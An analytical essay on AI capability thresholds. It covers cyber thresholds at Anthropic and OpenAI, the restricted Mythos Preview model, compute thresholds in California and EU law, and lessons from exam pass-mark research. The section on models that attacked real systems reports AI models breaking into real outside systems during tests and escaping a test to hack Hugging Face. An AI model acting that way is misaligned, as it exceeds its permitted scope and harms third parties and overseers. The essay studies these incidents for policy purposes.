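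Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omits the category, and the company gave no reason for removing it. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic had come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. That would fit the new policy's narrow definition of catastrophe and Anthropic's stated wish to keep the policy focused on its most central measures.

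Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's AI law, which took effect in January 2026. The framework covers cyber offence and sorts models into tiers of capability, so Anthropic did have written cyber levels of a kind. But that document was meant to satisfy regulators, while Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as its own view of best practice.

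The timing was still odd. That same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) describes as a notable jump in cyber capability. Also in February, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) stated that every member company, Anthropic included, had published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It added that cyber thresholds can be hard to set.

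METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, shows that a cyber threshold can be drafted. A model crosses it by solving, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer must then check the identity of customers who want the model's advanced cyber abilities. METR offers this threshold as an illustration rather than a recommendation, and someone else could reasonably have chosen four or 16 hours. But it is specific enough for two evaluators to test the same model against it and compare their results.

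Anthropic lost very little flexibility and shed few duties when it removed the category, because under the old policy it had promised only to study the problem. One of the few measures mentioned in that policy was to give advanced models to selected users first, which the company did in April.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux to take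 complete control of a machine. Developers had fixed the flaws in all three examples before Anthropic described them.

This is more direct evidence than either company had about biology, because OpenBSD's maintainers can confirm that a flaw in it is real.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. However, Quinn, a technology journalist, reported that AISI couldn't determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

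This uncertainty probably wouldn't have mattered under OpenAI's threshold, because a model can also reach the High level by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had done that, and someone who took OpenAI's wording literally could even have argued that it reached the Critical level.

Anthropic attributed its decision to restrict the model to a "large increase in capabilities" rather than to the model reaching a particular level. It said explicitly that its Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required the restriction.

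Under Project Glasswing, 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that look after open-source software. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

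Restricting who can use a model works only as well as the developer controls access, and that control failed almost immediately for Mythos Preview. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, recounts that contractors at outside firms gained unauthorised access to several models in April, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview. They didn't get the model's weights, and Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out.

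Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to release models of this class once it had better safeguards. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview, but has additional classifiers that block dangerous requests, and Anthropic passes some requests to a weaker model instead. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to invited users. In October, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three tiers of access for security professionals, who can apply to use its strongest models with less blocking.

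So by June, the public could use a model at least as capable as the one that had been too dangerous to release in April. The difference was in the safeguards, so the danger now depended on how easily someone could get round them. Anthropic and its Glasswing partners drafted a scale for rating such workarounds. SecurityBrief UK reports that a workaround counts as severe only if it gives attackers something beyond what is already widely available, or greatly reduces the skill, time or money they need. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in 2021. Help finding it before then would have been a major gain for attackers, but today it would give them nothing new because ordinary scanners can find it.

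### What OpenAI's written threshold changed

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. This was a precaution, as OpenAI's biological rating had been the year before. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached the threshold, but couldn't rule it out.

Its tests consisted of professional-level hacking puzzles, web applications with known flaws, and a set of simulated networks, and weren't designed to give definitive evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that OpenAI counts a simulated network as solved if the model succeeds in any of 16 attempts. A model that succeeds in only one attempt in ten would therefore be counted as solving a given network about 81 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). This is a sensible way to avoid missing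 a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't show that a criminal could rely on the model.

Because of the rating, OpenAI added extra monitoring, gave vetted security professionals fuller access, and sent suspicious requests to a less capable model. It still released GPT-5.3-Codex to paying ChatGPT users the same day. OpenAI handled GPT-5.5 in much the same way in April.

| Model | Written cyber threshold | Who could use it |
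|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | High, as a precaution | Paying users, with safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | None in Anthropic's main policy | Selected organisations |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | High | The public, with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | None in Anthropic's main policy | The public, with safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | None in Anthropic's main policy | Invited users |

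OpenAI, which had a written cyber threshold, acted two months before Anthropic, which had none, but Anthropic's restrictions were stricter. Some of that difference arose because Mythos Preview was the more capable model. By June, the two companies had nearly the same policy for public releases, which was to let everyone use the model and filter dangerous requests. OpenAI's threshold determined when it added safeguards, but the company still had to decide how strict to make them.

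### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, pointing out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests and that releasing GPT-5.5 hadn't led to disaster. In June, Epoch AI collected the public evidence and distinguished between finding flaws and exploiting them. Anthropic had announced these two abilities together, and an attacker needs both.

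To measure exploitation ability, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index, using a version of the method behind its general capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the 90 per cent interval was wide, at three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

The sceptics had been misled partly because some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the tests were also too easy to separate the two models, because both scored near the maximum. Harder tests showed a gap. On a set of complete simulated attacks from the security company Irregular, Mythos Preview succeeded 29.2 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6 per cent, while models from Google and Meta never succeeded. A threshold based on one of the easy tests would have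 treated Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as equally dangerous.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. In April, 21 major organisations reported 142 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 average, and in May they reported 262 per cent more. But Anthropic had just given these and other organisations up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

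The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, gives a better comparison because its developers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. The startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws mattered.

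These findings support the restriction, though not everything Anthropic said about the model. Epoch AI thinks that if models like this became widely available, developers would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. A head start would help defenders in that situation, because a fixed flaw is of little use to attackers once people install the update. Project Glasswing therefore produced a benefit that outsiders can partly measure, unlike the biological safeguards of 2025.

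The absence of a disaster after GPT-5.5's release is little evidence about whether Anthropic was too cautious, because GPT-5.5 was weaker than Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released it with safeguards.

### Models that attacked real systems

Later that summer, several models did attack real organisations, but nobody had asked them to. AISI had given models internet access and removed their usual safeguards for a test. ai.rud.is gives the figures from the institute's account: in ten of 122 runs of one exercise in late July, a model acted against real targets on the internet. Of the 19 separate actions, Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. (This doesn't show that Mythos 5 was more prone to it, since the comparison depends on how many of the runs each model had.)

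Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four other incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests meant to be simulated. A set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

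These incidents are better evidence of capability than results from a simulated network, because the systems were real. They don't show that the models could defeat strong defences, since the victims may have been easy targets. They also exposed a danger that cyber thresholds mostly don't cover, because the users were testers who were supposed to have access. OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's restriction are both meant to keep dangerous skills away from malicious users. Models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all involved, although only the first two companies had written cyber thresholds.

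Anthropic had no cyber category for this evidence. Its August risk report has no chapter or rating for cyberattacks, although the blogger at ai.rud.is considers cyberattacks the largest single reason for the report's changes. Anthropic instead cited the incidents to support its higher rating of the risk from misaligned models, though it acknowledged that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. That was a reasonable precaution, but a misalignment rating doesn't measure how much the models would help a criminal.

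### Attacks with cheap models

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. The centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

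Anthropic may still have been right to hold back Mythos Preview, since the attacks might have been much worse if the attackers had been using a model like that with no safeguards. But a large increase in attacks can happen without the most capable models. Anterola and colleagues had expected most of the added harm to come from less sophisticated crime, and the centre's report fits that expectation, although it gives no total in dollars.

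### Whether Anthropic needed a line

The restriction looks like a good decision, and Anthropic made it without a cyber threshold in its main policy. Someone who thinks thresholds are arbitrary could reasonably conclude that the company didn't need one. Its staff saw a large jump in ability, recognised the danger and acted. A threshold from 2024 might have specified the wrong skill, or led them to argue about a cut-off when the flaws in OpenBSD and Linux were enough evidence.

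But Mythos Preview was an easy case. Most people would have hesitated to release a model after seeing it find serious flaws in every major operating system. Thresholds are most useful for models that are less obviously dangerous, and Claude Opus 4.6 may have been one of them. IAPS considered it a notable jump, and Anthropic released it to the public in February. That decision may well have been right, but the company's main policy contained no cyber level to check it against. Judging the unwritten approach by Mythos Preview alone leaves out the occasions when the company might have held a model back and didn't.

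The decision is also weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if holding back a model were very costly. The company gave up public sales of Mythos Preview, but it kept some of the world's largest companies as users and released a comparable model within nine weeks. Suppose an observer thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be a company that would hold back a dangerous model at almost any cost or one that would do so only when the cost is bearable. If the first kind of company had a 95 per cent chance of restricting Mythos Preview and the second a 70 per cent chance, the restriction should raise the observer's confidence that Anthropic is the first kind from 50 per cent to about 58 per cent.

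A written threshold might not have held under pressure either. Anthropic could have deleted it as easily as it deleted the cyber category, and it had already dropped its implied promise to pause. But when a company removes a written threshold, people notice, as Williams and Freund did within weeks. If a company instead becomes more tolerant of risk from one release to the next, outsiders have no text to compare.

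The attacks with cheap models raise a harder problem because they affect both written and unwritten thresholds. Suppose, as an invented example, that open models cause 300 extra successful attacks a year. If a developer released a stronger model without safeguards, criminals would switch to it and the total would rise to 500, so holding the model back prevents 200 attacks a year. A year later, an open model matches the stronger model, the total reaches 500 anyway, and holding the stronger model back no longer prevents any attacks.

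As with biological weapons, the result depends on the baseline. A threshold that compares a model with a world without AI would show 500 extra attacks in both years. One that compares it with whatever else is available, as Anthropic's draft scale for workarounds does, would show 200 in the first year and none in the second. The measured danger would disappear in the year the actual number of attacks rose, and every developer could truthfully report that its own model added almost nothing.

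The blogger at ai.rud.is believes that GLM 5.3, which is available without Anthropic's restrictions, is as capable as Mythos 5, but cites no test results. If the blogger is right, Anthropic's restriction on Mythos 5 had lost most of its value by August, though that would not make the original decision wrong.

Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. Under that standard, the 500 attacks would still count. But the promise applies to the company's risk reports, and since February the policy hasn't required those reports to cover cyberattacks.

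## The training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations

Lawmakers mostly regulate expensive models, although many of the autumn's attackers used cheap ones. California's and New York's frontier AI laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the European Union uses a threshold of 10^25. People probably call these thresholds arbitrary more often than any others, because a power of ten looks like a guess. They are also the easiest to test, because a developer can count the operations.

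### Counting the operations

A dense language model uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) for every token of text. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, so

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That took 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

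Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters go into the formula. Companies rarely publish the figures, so outsiders have to guess. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and were trained on 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens in all. The formula then gives 7.3 × 10^25, a little below the American threshold. Nesov had previously guessed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each, which gives 3.0 × 10^26. Both sets of guesses are reasonable, but only the earlier one puts the models over the threshold.

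California also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold. If reinforcement learning takes eight operations per parameter for each token (two to generate it and six to train on it), a model with 450 billion active parameters that had already used 7.3 × 10^25 operations would reach the threshold after 7.5 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning.

The law counts low-precision and high-precision operations equally, although chips can do low-precision ones faster. By Nesov's figures, Nvidia's Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many operations at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. Two companies could therefore use the same chips for the same number of days and end up on different sides of the threshold.

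### Where the numbers came from

| Rule | Line | What follows for a model above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (October 2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer reports its training plans, security and safety tests to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | The law presumes "systemic risk", so the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
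| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | The developer publishes a report on the model and tells the state about critical safety incidents. If its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, it also needs a public safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Large developers have duties much like California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The executive order gave no reason for choosing 10^26 operations. It used the number as a stopgap until the Commerce Department could write a better definition. No known model had reached it, and outside estimates of the training compute for GPT-4, then the strongest model, were around 2 × 10^25 operations. The threshold therefore applied only to the next generation of models.

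The European Commission explained in 2023 that it chose 10^25 because that threshold would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, whose capabilities nobody yet understood well enough. Both thresholds are therefore based on the compute used to train the largest models in 2023, with 10^25 just below that level and 10^26 some way above it. Neither is based on an estimate of how much harm a model trained with that much compute could do.

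In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which used a threshold of 10^26 operations, partly because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advised lawmakers to prepare to change the measure as well as the number. A few months later Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses 10^26. This isn't necessarily inconsistent with his veto, because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so a badly placed threshold does less damage than it would have done in the stricter SB 1047.

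Officials have hardly reassessed either number since. Under the EU's law, the Commission can change its threshold and is expected to do so as algorithms improve, but its July 2025 guidelines left the threshold at 10^25. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the definition is still appropriate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank.

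### How many models were supposed to cross

In 2025, Epoch AI projected that about ten models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 paper by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 operations and 103 to 306 above 10^25 by the end of 2028 (90 per cent intervals).

In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts could identify only a few models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including some from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major developers to follow soon. That was consistent with both forecasts.

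In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. As backslashN notes, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the company hadn't left out a large part of the training.

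The disclosure makes the forecasts hard to score. They start from outside estimates of past models' training compute, and counting the models that have since crossed the threshold requires the same kind of estimate. If outsiders overestimate every model's compute fourfold, as Nesov seems to have done for Opus, then every model they place between 1 and 4 × 10^26 operations is actually below the threshold. A forecast of ten models above the threshold could then look accurate when the true number was two or three.

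Kaplan's article gives little sign that developers stopped just short of 10^26 operations to avoid the law. Many of the models used "considerably less" than that, and a company that was only trying to avoid the threshold would have had no reason to stay so far below it.

### A fixed number and better algorithms

Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. In late 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If so, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take C₀ / 6^t operations in t years:

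| Years later | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

In about 15 months, a model trained with less compute than the European threshold could match one that just reaches the American threshold today. At the same rate of progress, the operations needed to match a given model would have fallen by a factor of about 260 in the little over three years between the executive order and Kaplan's article. If the true rate were only threefold a year, the factor would still be about 30.

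The calculation probably overstates what small developers can do. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times as efficient. A developer with a small budget therefore can't count on the full sixfold gain each year.

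Even so, the effect is large near the threshold. Nesov supposes that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed in 2026 are about three times as efficient. If so, a company using those methods could match Fable 5 with about 10^26 operations, and a further modest improvement would bring such a model below the threshold. backslashN considers this bad news for proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, since dangerous models may soon not need one.

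Meanwhile, growing budgets push more models above the threshold, so Kumar and Manning expect each year to bring more new crossings than the last. Over time, a fixed threshold can therefore catch more models that have become ordinary and miss more dangerous models that were trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

No single correction fixes both problems. Lawmakers would have to lower the threshold every year to keep covering the same capability, whereas they could keep covering only the leading models by tying it to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning calculate that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would cover 14 to 16 models a year until 2028, which is a manageable number. But a dangerous capability would then go unexamined as soon as it was no longer new, which is when more people can get access to it.

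### The case for a first filter

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they serve as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and were never meant to measure danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend this use in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute suits it because compute is expensive, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider with the right records can check it. Heim and Koessler don't think compute alone should determine which safeguards a model needs, and the experts in the OECD survey largely agreed.

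A filter like this should have few misses, because nobody examines the models it passes over. If it catches 60 per cent of the dangerous models and later tests catch 90 per cent of those, the whole process catches 54 per cent, and even perfect later tests would raise that only to 60. Many more false alarms are acceptable, because when a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer only has to have it examined. Suppose an examination costs $5 million and leaving a dangerous model unexamined causes $1 billion in expected harm. By the rule for weighing misses against false alarms, any model with more than a 0.5 per cent chance of being dangerous is then worth examining.

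Training compute separates models by risk over a wide range. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, takes about 8 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the American threshold. Thousands of such models exist, and hardly anyone thinks the state should examine each of them for catastrophic risks. Any threshold between 10^24 and 10^26 would rightly exempt them.

Among the leading models the line does much worse. These four are among the best documented, though their positions relative to the line rest on outside estimates:

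| Model | Above 10^26? | Evidence about the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Probably | OpenAI gave it no "High" rating |
| o3 (April 2025) | Probably not | Beat 94 per cent of virologists on SecureBio's test |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Probably not | Had biological safeguards, and automated tests couldn't rule out that it matched an entry-level researcher |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Probably | Anthropic withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability |

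The threshold covers Mythos Preview but misses o3 and Opus 4.6, both of which clearly deserved an examination. GPT-4.5 was at most a false alarm with minor consequences. Four hand-picked models are not enough to estimate a miss rate, and any filter is least accurate near its cut-off. But Kaplan's disclosure covers most of a leading developer's models for a year, which suggests that these misses aren't due to chance.

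The figures for o3 suggest why the misses happen. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists almost the same pretraining loss for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, at 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902. But on Anthropic's capability index, o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 scored 22 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, also with similar losses, scored 130, 133 and 140. The later models evidently gained most of their ability after pretraining. California's count includes reinforcement learning, so it would cover some of this later training, but the gain in ability need not be proportional to the operations.

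The Carnegie Endowment gives DeepSeek's models as another example of risk below the threshold. The US government's testers found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models. This is weaker evidence that the threshold misses dangerous models, because a jailbreak is dangerous only if the model can do something harmful once its refusals are gone. But a competitive model can be far below the threshold. DeepSeek reports that its V3 model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one.

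Sparing small developers is a good reason to have a compute threshold, but a threshold lower than 10^26 operations would also spare them. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 10^26 operations take roughly 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million. A run at the European threshold of 10^25 costs $14 million, still far more than most universities and start-ups can spend on one model. The European threshold would therefore affect very few small developers, and it would cover Opus 4.6 if Nesov's estimate is right.

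A threshold based on a company's total compute spending would be harder to outgrow. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, enough to pay for about 70 training runs at the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of the money presumably went on experiments, unreleased models and serving customers, none of which counts toward a given model's training compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company's total compute may be a better measure of the company's importance than the size of any single run.

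### Covered through another model

Anthropic almost certainly falls under California's law despite its small training runs. The law covers a developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the threshold. Kaplan wrote that "most" of the year's models were below it, and Nesov thinks that Mythos and Fable were probably above. Anthropic has also published a framework to comply with the law, and its annual revenue is far above $500 million. OpenAI and xAI had probably crossed the threshold by 2025.

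But the law can cover a company without covering all its models. The California State Assembly's summary of the law describes a safety framework that applies to the developer's "frontier models", which are defined as those above 10^26 operations. The duty to publish a report on each new model has the same limit. On a literal reading, Anthropic could follow its framework for Fable and leave out an Opus model that used 7.3 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic has chosen to publish system cards for its Opus models, so the public has lost little so far, but the law may not require it to continue.

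Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, widens the gap. Nesov suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the Mythos generation in this way. California's definition doesn't mention distillation, so it is unclear whether any of the larger model's operations count towards the smaller one's total. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

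A company that keeps every model below the threshold has no duties under SB 53. At present this probably matters most for efficient developers such as DeepSeek, but as algorithms improve, more companies will be able to build a dangerous model without crossing the threshold. The EU partly addresses this problem by allowing the Commission to designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

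California's SB 53 may not cover what a model does, even if the model is above the threshold. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't apply to the hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had originally opposed the law. SB 53 seems not to have applied because its definition of a critical safety incident requires death or injury in cases of lost control. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for a wider definition that would include such incidents.

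California's later proposals could make the compute threshold less important. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026), the governor recommended baseline standards for "all AI companies", independent testing at every stage, and a power to cap self-improving AI. Applying the standards to every company would cover developers below 10^26, but it would also burden the small developers that the threshold was meant to spare. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a 13-author report on how to put SB 53 into practice, still treats which companies to cover as an open question. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency is the right starting point for all three states because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A lower threshold would fit that approach well, since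 a duty to publish places little burden on a developer whose model turns out to be harmless.

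## How a study could settle the question

Examiners had much the same dispute in the 1970s about whether pass marks are arbitrary. A pass mark divides a smooth scale of ability at one point, so a candidate just above it is hardly more competent than one just below. But examiners can give the same questions to many separate panels and compare the pass marks they set. Several groups of researchers have done this, and their results suggest how to design a similar test for AI thresholds.

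### The Angoff method

The most widely used way to set a pass mark comes from a footnote that William Angoff, an American testing specialist, wrote in 1971. Each judge imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates, for every question, the chance that this candidate would get it right. The sum of these chances is the score that the judge expects from a barely competent candidate. The panel then averages its members' sums:

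pass mark = (1/J) × Σ pᵢⱼ

Here J is the number of judges, pᵢⱼ is judge j's estimate for question i, and Σ means adding up the estimates for all questions and judges.

*An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) gives an example in which 13 judges set the pass mark for a ten-question test. In the first round, their individual pass marks ranged from 57 to 82 per cent. Panels often let judges compare their ratings before a second round, and in this example the range narrowed to 63 to 79 per cent. The average was 73.8 per cent, so a candidate needed eight correct answers. Any one judge's second-round mark would have required seven or eight.

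An exam's pass mark expresses the idea of a barely competent candidate as a number. A cut-off does the same for a capability threshold. For example, 40 per cent on a virology test might be the cut-off for "substantial help to a novice".

### Glass's charge and the reply

The educational researcher Gene Glass attacked these methods in a much-discussed 1978 article. In an earlier version of the argument, *Standards and Criteria* (1976), he concluded that every known method was either "blatantly arbitrary" or rested on arbitrary premises.

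Glass's most striking evidence came from a study in which the same eight judges set a pass mark for a professional examination by two methods. In the Nedelsky method, judges cross out the answers that a barely competent candidate would recognise as wrong and assume that the candidate guesses among the rest. In the Ebel method, they group the questions by difficulty and relevance, then decide what share of each group the candidate should get right. The Nedelsky method gave a pass mark of 46 per cent and the Ebel method gave 69 per cent. Using simple assumptions about the scores, Glass estimated that 63 per cent of candidates would pass at the lower mark and 7 per cent at the higher.

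Glass also doubted that minimal competence exists. Whatever minimum typing speed an employer sets for secretaries, somebody slower is probably doing the job well enough. He preferred to ask whether performance was rising or falling, which people can judge without an absolute standard. But he admitted that someone would still have to decide how large a fall calls for action, and that decision needs a threshold.

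The usual reply came from James Popham, another testing specialist. In *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, a 1980 review, Shepard summarises his argument that a standard can depend on judgement without being capricious. One panel might have good reasons for a pass mark of 65 per cent and another for 70. Shepard accepts this but doesn't think it refutes Glass, because any pass mark still separates people who are virtually identical.

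Some of Glass's critics also argued that a flawed standard is better than none. Shepard thinks this holds only if pass-or-fail decisions will be made anyway and the benefits outweigh the harm from wrong classifications. AI developers meet the first condition, since they have to decide whether to release each model. A study would have to find out, among other things, whether they meet the second.

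Cizek recounts that the argument faded without being resolved. Many specialists stopped looking for a "true" pass mark and began to judge standards by the procedure used to set them, much as courts ask whether a defendant had due process. Under American professional guidelines, examiners should publish their method, their reasons and the judges' qualifications. A good procedure gives a line a justification, but it doesn't show that another panel following the same procedure would put the line in the same place.

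### How far pass marks vary

In Taylor, Gurnell and colleagues' *Variability in passing standards for graduation-level knowledge questions across UK Medical Schools*, the schools used their normal procedures to set pass marks for a shared set of final examination questions:

| | 2013/14 | 2014/15 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools compared | 19 | 26 |
| Lowest pass mark | 52.0% | 48.1% |
| Gap between lowest and highest | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |
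| Range of the middle half of schools | 5.7 points | 6.5 points |

School representatives had said that a gap of 4 points between the strictest and most lenient school would matter. The actual gaps were several times as large, though most schools were much closer together than the extremes. Schools that were strict one year tended to be strict the next (correlation 0.57), so the differences weren't all noise. Taylor and colleagues found no significant difference between schools using versions of the Angoff method and those using versions of the Ebel method.

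Nine Australian medical schools set more similar pass marks, but they often disagreed about which questions a weak student would find hard. In *Standard setting in Australian medical schools*, Ward, Chiavaroli and colleagues (2018) found pass marks between 50 and 60 per cent for the same 49 questions, while the correlations between the schools' ratings ranged from −0.12 to 0.63. Judges also expected too much on hard questions and too little on easy ones. One school rated 39 of the 49 questions at 50 per cent. Two panels that did this would agree almost perfectly, but we would learn very little about the questions from their agreement.

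A few points can matter a great deal to candidates. In *Variation in performance on common content items at UK medical schools*, Hope, Kluth and colleagues (2021) calculated that a pass mark failing 5 per cent of students at high-scoring schools would fail up to 40 per cent at low-scoring ones. But Taylor and colleagues knew of no concerns that the more lenient schools were producing incompetent doctors. New doctors work under supervision and students must pass many other assessments, so the exact pass mark on one paper may not matter much for patients.

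Most examining bodies rely on a single panel to set a pass mark, which can make the mark look more stable than it is. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results*, analysed six exercises that each used three panels. In four of the six, differences between panels made up a large part of the total error. They advise treating the spread within one panel as the minimum variation to expect from repeating the exercise.

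These studies show that pass marks vary, but they can't fully explain why. *Variation in assessment and standard setting practices across UK undergraduate medicine* (MacDougall, 2015) discusses five schools that applied the Angoff method to the same clinical examination and reached markedly different pass marks. The schools may have had different ideas of minimal competence, or the method may have been a poor way of turning a shared idea into a number. A study of AI thresholds should collect enough information to distinguish between such explanations.

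### A blinded panel

Researchers could test how stable a threshold is by sending the same evidence files to independent experts. For example, they could prepare 30 files on models that came near a biological or cyber threshold. Each file would contain the test results, the methods and a description of who could use the model, but not the developer's name, the date or the decision.

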